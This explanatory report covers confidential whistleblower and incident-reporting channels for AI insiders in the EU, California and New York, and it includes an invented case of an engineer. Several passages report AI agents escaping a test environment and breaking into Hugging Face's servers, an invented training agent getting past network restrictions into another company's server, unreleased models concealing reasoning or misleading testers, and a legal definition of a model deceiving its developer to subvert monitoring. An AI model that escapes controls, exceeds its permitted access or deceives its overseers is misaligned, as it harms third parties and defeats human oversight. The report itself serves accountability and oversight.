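# Confidential channels for reporting dangerous AI incidents and unsafe training practices

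## What a confidential reporting channel is and what it has to balance

A confidential reporting channel lets a person or company tell an office about a danger while the office keeps some of the information secret, which may be the reporter's name, business information in the report, or both. For example, NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites NASA's channel as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report.

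In artificial intelligence (AI), such channels take reports of dangerous incidents, such as an AI system breaking into a computer that its makers never meant it to reach, and of unsafe training practices, such as a company loosening a safeguard while it is still building a model. These channels are new. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, opened one for AI professionals in November 2025. It was the first in the world, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, a group that advises AI insiders and finds lawyers for them, had some input into the channel's policies, so it is not a fully independent source.

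An *insider report* comes from a developer's current or former employee or contractor, acting without the developer's authority. In a *developer incident report*, the developer itself tells a public body about an incident with its own models. A developer can attach logs and make its engineers available for questions, but it also decides what to leave out. An insider may know what the company left out but be unable to prove it. Developers may also report incidents to the public. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

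Either kind of report goes to a *receiving body*, the office that takes it in and decides what to do with it. An insider can report through an *internal channel*, to managers or the board, or through an *external channel*, to someone outside the company. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers employees an internal channel with an option to stay anonymous and protection from retaliation (dismissal or any other harm done to someone for reporting). OpenAI's internal channel runs through the company's legal team, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objects that the same lawyers would have to defend the company against the complaint.

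Whistleblowers often report concerns inside their organisation first and go outside it later. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside it.

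The body that receives a *confidential report* knows who made it and keeps the name secret. If the report is *anonymous*, the body can't leak the name because it doesn't know it, but it also can't check that the reporter holds the job they claim to hold. The EU AI Office's channel combines the two approaches. Its software lets staff and an anonymous reporter exchange messages, and staff need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. Someone could presumably start anonymously and give their name later. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported anonymously, but Beri and Baker distrust this figure because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous enough to be included in such a sample.

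### Two kinds of secrecy

People use the word "confidential" for two kinds of secrecy without distinguishing them, although either can exist without the other. Keeping the reporter's identity secret protects them from retaliation. *Commercial confidentiality* protects trade secrets and other business information by law or contract.

A newspaper story based on unnamed employees publishes what they know but withholds their names. A former employee can instead criticise a company under their own name while keeping its technical secrets. In the case of Frances Haugen, who left Facebook and accused it of putting profit before safety, both her name and the company's documents became public.

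A channel can protect both the reporter's identity and the company's secrets, but each protection needs its own mechanism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a scheme in which AI companies send all their relevant employees to visit an outside inspector, the "Verifier". Every visit lasts the same amount of time, so a long conversation doesn't reveal who made a report. Each employee may disclose only a very small amount of information, which protects the company's secrets. The scheme would be cumbersome for large firms such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

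Confidentiality for the reporter's name and confidentiality for the company's trade secrets protect different people, which affects who may lift each protection. A reporter can consent to the release of their own name but not of the company's trade secrets, and the company has no good claim to learn the reporter's name. Information kept from the public can still be shared with the government. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can disclose sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. They would let agencies keep incident reports confidential while passing anonymised findings to other developers who could learn from them.

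The separation is harder to maintain in a small team. If twelve people know about an incident, a published description narrows the search for the reporter to those twelve, and a precise technical detail may narrow it to two. An office that wants to protect the reporter may then have to withhold facts that aren't trade secrets.

### Cooperation, timeliness and credibility

What should all this secrecy achieve? A channel has to balance three things.

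*Cooperation* means that insiders report and developers hand over evidence. Insiders have reason to hesitate. In Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers, 57–67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information), and more than 40% feared it. Because the sample includes only people who spoke up, it can't be used to estimate how many others stayed silent, or how many of those would have reported if promised confidentiality. Developers may withhold evidence if they expect competitors to read it. A legal duty to report does not guarantee cooperation, since Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as reactions to vaccines.

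*Timeliness* means acting while the harm can still be prevented. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event, and where they could date its end, it had typically lasted about three years. An AI company can start and finish a training run in far less time. Confidentiality can delay action by days or weeks, because the receiving body must work out whom it can question, and which documents it can use, without exposing its source.

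*Credibility* requires that the receiving body have grounds to believe the report and that the public have grounds to believe the channel does something. Outsiders cannot tell whether an office that publishes nothing is doing excellent work or none. AIWI, though enthusiastic, concedes that it cannot verify the EU AI Office's protections in practice and that the office has yet to prove its enforcement powers. Doubt that anyone would act on a report was also among the common deterrents to reporting that Beri and Baker recorded.

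These aims can conflict. Anonymity may encourage a frightened engineer to report but leave the receiving body with a claim it cannot check. A fast, open inspection may stop a dangerous practice but reveal to the company who reported it. Publishing the outcome gains an agency the public's trust but may make the next developer less forthcoming. The right balance also depends on how urgent the danger is. There is time to check a report carefully if it concerns a flaw in last year's model, but not if it concerns a training run in progress.

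### Why AI depends on insiders

Developers train and test their models out of public view, and most of what outsiders know about their practices is what the companies chose or were required to disclose. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues use, scored 14 large developers on public disclosure. They averaged 31% for disclosing their measures against risk. According to *Transformer*, some potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before a company releases a model, while only its own staff use it.

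By 2026, AI company staff were themselves worried about unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, more than two dozen sources told Axios about such models, some of which had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations during tests. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The public could not examine the models and had little way to judge the unnamed sources' claims.

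Another difficulty is that whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report violations of the law, while much of what insiders fear is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but legal. A New York Times report of June 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes a similar allegation. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Microsoft replied that the India tests had used no OpenAI model. Newspaper readers cannot tell which account is correct, but an office with the right to see Microsoft's records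 might have found out quickly.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats whistleblowing as a possible remedy because trade secret and copyright law can obstruct disclosure about AI systems. But *Transformer* notes that executives fear staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The campaign for these channels owes much to a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, described the terms OpenAI put to departing employees. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

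Kokotajlo refused. He had resigned that April, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He told the New York Times that his equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, and in a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, he put it at about 85% of his family's net worth. He explained there that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, but added that he was "still not completely free to speak" because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. A duty to keep technical information secret protects information a competitor could use, whereas a promise never to criticise the company protects its reputation and can silence a warning that contains no trade secret.

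OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox story. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. On 23 May the company told former staff that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees from those clauses. The exception was people whose promise not to disparage was mutual, according to a statement to CNBC that NBC Los Angeles carried.

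On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names and six did not, and all four signatories then working at OpenAI were among the six. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, nor punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
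- It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

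The principles provide for both kinds of secrecy, with an anonymous process to protect the reporter and a proviso about trade secrets to protect the company. In the last principle, the signatories accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public until then. OpenAI answered that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline is an internal channel, however, and the signatories had complained that staff could speak only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

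The argument continued in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, step by step) had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that examines AI models, then investigated, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR and gave no details, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was the safety concerns he had raised. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI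 defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns".

The public evidence does not show whether the company or the researchers are right. The company's stated reason is about protecting its information, while the researchers' complaint is about the safety of people who speak up, and a single conversation with an outside evaluator could affect both.

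### An invented case

The following company, engineer and events are invented. The company is headquartered in California and sells its models in Europe. It is a *frontier developer*, which California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

During a training run, an agent practising computer tasks got past the company's network restrictions and opened files on another company's server. Staff stopped the run and wrote an internal incident note. Four days later, managers restarted the run with looser restrictions because the old ones had made many of the practice tasks fail. The run has six weeks left. Nobody told the other company, a public body or any outside evaluator.

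An engineer in the California office, who had no part in the decision, comes across the incident note and then the configuration files from before and after the restart. About a dozen people can open both. The files show that the restrictions changed, but they also show much about how the company trains its models, which it treats as a trade secret. She signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined.

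She does not know whether the agent altered or copied anything on the other company's server. Managers may have added another safeguard that the files do not record, and the company's lawyers may have considered filing a report and decided that no law required one. Nobody has died, and she has heard of no financial loss.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical similar to the invented engineer's, in which an employee saw the danger before the Hugging Face breach and told a government body. Under US rules as of August 2026, it was unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. In the engineer's case, an incident has already happened and a run is still going, and she has to decide whom to tell, under what name, and how much of the files to show them.

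## Where insiders can report in Europe, California and New York

The engineer could report to the EU AI Office, California's Attorney General or New York's Attorney General. A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and can sue companies that break its laws. All three offices accept reports from AI company insiders, but some of those insiders may have no legal protection from retaliation. Protection depends on where the insider works, whether she is an employee or a contractor, and often whether the practice she reports breaks a law.

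### The EU AI Office

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is a website for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, or certain AI systems that the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its permitted users, and AIWI adds suppliers. People who work outside the EU may also use it.

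Reporters can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission, anonymous reporters can use the inbox to exchange messages with staff and follow their report's progress. These messages matter because a first report seldom contains everything an investigator needs. The office could ask the hypothetical engineer which restriction changed and when, and she could reply without revealing who she is. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

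Through the tool, the office welcomes information about breaches of the AI Act and any other activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". However, it can investigate and correct only breaches of the Act, and it refers people whose reports fall outside its scope to a national authority. The office may therefore read a report about a dangerous but lawful practice carefully but take no enforcement action.

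For the tool's first eight months, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law against retaliation, did not yet cover reports about the AI Act, so many users had only secrecy to protect them. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not protect people whose employers retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report. Reports that also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security could already qualify for protection under other EU laws. AIWI argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the directive applied from the start, but the Commission's warning shows that it read the law differently.

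The Commission gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the directive would begin to cover AI Act reports, according to both Pingen and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Both accounts predate August, so they can't confirm that this happened. Anyone planning to rely on the directive should have a lawyer confirm that coverage began as planned.

The directive protects a reporter even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true and might show a violation. But AIWI says it protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* warns that the AI Office cannot protect workers in the United States from retaliation. AIWI suggests that these workers may get protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission's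 whistleblower programme, which has its own procedure, if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders.

The AI Office also runs a complaints tool, which is separate from the whistleblower tool. Any person or organisation may complain, but they must identify themselves and give contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. The office treats complaints confidentially and asks for consent before referring one to a national authority.

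The complaints tool is also the wrong place for most concerns about how a company trains its models; the whistleblower tool is the place for an insider to report them. The complaints tool excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists these duties, which include incident reporting and cybersecurity and, for models that pose systemic risks, risk assessment and mitigation. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about breaches of these duties through a separate channel. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the complaints tool mainly covers products made by the same company as the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search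 engines.

### California's Attorney General

Two laws protect insiders in California. The older one, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It protects those who report information to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over them or power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added a right to report some dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees", defined as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

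A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a *catastrophic risk*. The law sets a high threshold for such a risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, and a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The AI model must also contribute in one of three ways:

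- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, points out that these conditions exclude a cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out, however much damage it does. If a model threatened hundreds of lives through many separate events, the risk might not count either, because no single incident would reach the threshold.

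It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, since stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be a critical safety incident. Or it could mean only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. The courts may have to decide, and until they do, employees may have to choose whether to report without knowing if they are covered.

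Neither law covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an early draft of SB 53 as covering "employees and contractors", but by the time of the committee's later analysis the bill mentioned only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, agree that a good lawyer might make this argument for some contractors. They also report that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute, so a developer can still use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from reporting concerns to a regulator.

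A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, including through the office's whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. LawAI objects that the law still does not require the Attorney General to accept anonymous reports or keep a whistleblower's name secret.

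California's Attorney General may share a report with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That list doesn't include the risk of identifying the reporter, although the law does say that the Attorney General's annual summary of reports must not compromise an employee's confidentiality. A careful office would presumably protect the reporter's name in both cases, but the law covers the company's interests in more detail.

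California's Attorney General can sue a *large frontier developer*, one with annual revenue above $500 million, for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report a critical safety incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published safety framework. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to act on a danger when the company has broken no law. SB 53 also does not require the Attorney General to tell insiders what happened to their reports.

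If a company punishes a covered employee for reporting, she can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

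California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which LawAI considers too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is a much more serious threat, but the employee has to bring it herself, probably after losing her job.

### The internal channel that California requires

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An employee who gets no serious answer after a month or two has a reason to report outside the company, and the quarterly sharing makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

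LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made an anonymous internal report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them to try. Employees can submit a report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under SB 53.

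The law requires a "reasonable" process without saying who should run it. LawAI shares *Transformer*'s concern about channels that a company's own lawyers run.

### Whether SB 53 widened protection

SB 53 widened what insiders can report, mostly through its rules for companies. Before SB 53, misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks and failures to follow a published safety framework often broke no law, so employees often had no violation to report. SB 53 made both illegal, and section 1102.5 therefore protects any employee who reports them, even one who is not a covered employee. LawAI calls this the law's major success. Ganz and Koch describe the right to report catastrophic risk itself as unprecedented.

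Critics mostly object that this right is too narrow. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the threshold arbitrary and hard to prove, and predicts long and expensive litigation. She contrasts it with the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law that protects whistleblowers without a monetary threshold. A pending federal bill would also protect AI workers, including contractors, without one. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

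SB 53 protects whistleblowers who have reasonable cause to believe there is a risk, so Luskin goes too far when she suggests that they must show the risk is real. LawAI considers the reasonable-cause standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with California's existing law. LawAI also expects that an employee who sues for retaliation could recover damages, although Luskin complains that SB 53 does not specify damages or back pay. The law supports LawAI's reading because its remedies are in addition to those in other state laws.

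Her objection to the threshold is stronger. An engineer may know that a safeguard is missing without being able to estimate how many people its absence could kill. Few insiders could confidently say that a risk passes 50 deaths or injuries, and those who can't may say nothing. For most employees, SB 53 is useful because of the duties it places on companies, since employees can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework.

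Insiders also need to believe that the office will understand them. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier company employees in which every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI, and he and Ganz do not say how many people answered, so the survey shows only that some employees have these doubts. They report that California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert, and suggest that American insiders who find no expert office at home may turn to the EU AI Office.

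### New York's Attorney General

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by AI developers (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office invited confidential reports of "unsafe and illegal conduct that may put New Yorkers at risk", according to Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*. James's own statement asked for information about AI technologies "that are violating the law". It is therefore unclear how interested her office is in practices that are dangerous but legal.

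Our Town Downtown describes the 2026 portal as new, but it may be the same system that the office launched in 2019. *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (Maimin and McGee, 2019) describes a general whistleblower portal announced that October. According to Cadwalader's *NY AG launches online whistleblower portal*, people who want to stay anonymous reach it through Tor, a browser that hides a user's location. An insider should check what the current portal offers before assuming that she can stay anonymous. Neither account of the 2026 call mentions a duty to reply to her.

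James's office can already act on some kinds of AI incident. An overview on Mondaq lists the SHIELD Act, a state law that requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which the office can seek civil remedies for hacking. From 1 January 2027, the office can also enforce the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI models, which will require developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

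On 17 November 2026, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigators across the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). That help could make a large difference to an insider whose evidence is a set of configuration files. But the office was still looking for attorneys for the unit in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), so somebody who reported in September may have had to wait for specialists.

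The RAISE Act as enacted has no whistleblower protections of its own, though an earlier version of the bill did. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes a version that protected employees who told their employer or the Attorney General about a "substantial risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Cooley says the 2026 amendment removed a section that had covered employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

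New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's, which limits the loss. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, as quoted in the New York Department of Labor's *Notice of employee rights protections obligations under labor law*. JD Supra's *Employers Beware* explains that employees are protected even if they are mistaken. LawAI adds that the law covers contractors and that a serious danger to even one person is enough. An insider in New York may therefore be better protected under this law than she would have been under the RAISE bill alone, which set a threshold of 100 people.

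### The channels compared

| | EU whistleblower tool | EU complaints tool | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may report** | People with a professional link to a provider, including contractors and people outside the EU | Any person or organisation | Any employee, about violations of law; covered employees, also about catastrophic risks | Anyone with information |
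| **What they may report** | Breaches of the AI Act; other dangers to rights, health or public trust | Breaches involving AI systems the office supervises, but not breaches of general-purpose model duties | Violations of law; dangers above the threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion | Unsafe and illegal conduct that may put New Yorkers at risk |
| **Anonymity** | Yes, with an inbox for questions | No | SB 53 does not guarantee it | Yes on the 2019 portal; check the current one |
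| **Protection from retaliation** | Whistleblower Directive, due from 2 August 2026, for contracts under EU law | The tool adds none beyond confidential handling | Section 1102.5 and SB 53, for employees only | General state law, which also covers contractors; none in the RAISE Act |
| **What the office can do** | Investigate and enforce the AI Act; refer other reports | Assess the complaint; refer it with consent | Sue large frontier developers for up to $1 million per violation; pass reports to other bodies | Sue under data security and hacking laws, and under the RAISE Act from 2027 |
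| **What it must tell the reporter** | Receipt, whether it can act, and what followed | Whether the complaint falls outside its remit | Nothing under SB 53 | No stated duty |

The public cannot yet tell how many insiders have used these channels. Neither the Commission's pages on its tools nor the accounts of James's call give a number. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary each year, but only of reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

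### What the engineer could report

In California, the hypothetical engineer is safest reporting that her company broke a law, because any employee may report that. If the company's revenue is above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Suppose the framework requires a review before any run resumes after an agent escapes. The engineer could then report the restart four days later as a specific violation. If the framework requires only "appropriate measures", a violation would be much harder to show.

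She might also claim that the company failed to report the break-in to the state, but that claim is weaker because most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or very large damage. A third possible claim is that the agent's intrusion broke a hacking law. It is harder to say whether a company breaks such a law when its agent enters a server by accident, so she should ask a lawyer before relying on that claim.

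To report the danger itself, she would have to be a covered employee. She has a good argument that she is one if her job includes maintaining the restrictions on agents, but a poor one if she only designs their practice tasks. SB 53 lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the dangers it covers. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that the looser restrictions create a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Her files may not be enough to support that belief, since she knows of only one server and no financial loss.

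The EU AI Office would accept her report because her company provides models in Europe. She could cite the AI Act's duties on incident reporting, cybersecurity and risk mitigation, and the office would have to decide whether they apply to a model still in training. But EU law would not protect her from retaliation, because she works in California under a Californian contract. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its protected recipients, and it is uncertain whether the AI Office counts as a "government agency" under section 1102.5. If she reports only to the AI Office, her only protection may be anonymity, which would be weak because only about a dozen people at her company can open the files she would be describing.

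New York's Attorney General might be interested if the other company's server held New Yorkers' data. According to Legal 500, some states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that intruded on other companies' websites. New York's employment law probably would not protect an engineer in California. California's Section 1102.5 might protect her if she reports a violation of law, since New York's Attorney General is a government agency.

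If she were a contractor, the AI Office would still take her report, but she would probably lose California's protections unless a court agreed that she was really an employee. SB 53 would not entitle her to use the company's internal channel either. A contractor doing the same work in the company's New York office could claim protection under that state's general law, and a contractor in Europe could seek it under the Whistleblower Directive.

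Suppose the restart broke no law because the company's framework allowed it. The AI Office could take a report but might have nothing to enforce, and the directive would protect a European colleague only if she reasonably believed the practice was a violation. To be protected in California, the engineer would need to be a covered employee with reason to fear a catastrophe, and the Attorney General might still lack the power to intervene. A colleague in New York would only need to reasonably believe there was a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She would be better protected than the engineer, but James's office might also lack the power to stop the run.

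## What developers must report themselves, and what falls below the threshold

The engineer's company told nobody about the break-in, and it may not have had to. Developers have to report far fewer incidents than an outsider would probably guess. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and a California official later told a hearing that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report it.

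### What SB 53 requires of developers

Developers send their incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, and not to the Attorney General. They must report *critical safety incidents*, which the California Legislature defined as any of four things:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
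- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It does not count if the model does this in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

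"Catastrophic risk" has the same meaning, and the same high threshold, as in the employee protections.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Under the full section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to.

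If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This deadline is of limited use because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. For example, if a developer loses control of a model that is about to injure someone, the loss of control doesn't meet the definition until the injury happens, so the 24 hours don't start unless the incident qualifies in some other way.

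Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and tell the office about, large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty applies even if nothing has gone wrong, so it gives the state its best chance of learning about a dangerous model before release. But the company writes the summary, and the state doesn't automatically get the full assessment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis written shortly before passage, shows that legislators had removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential.

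Almost none of this information becomes public. California's public records law does not cover incident reports or internal-use summaries, and Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff who need them. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

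Until that report appears, outsiders can't tell whether developers have filed anything. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Developers may want to report less serious incidents voluntarily, but the law may not shield those reports from public records requests. The exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", which may leave out reports of anything below that threshold, although other exemptions might still protect a company's trade secrets. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company not to report less serious incidents.

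### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*, so it did not apply to incidents in 2026.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to report a much wider range of incidents. It covered events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone was hurt. The 2026 amendments replaced this with a definition close to California's, so New York will mostly learn of the same incidents as California, but sooner.

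The EU starts from a different definition. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must report *serious incidents* to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
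- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "undue delay", but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory's first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for the other kinds of serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

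| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; the code is voluntary |
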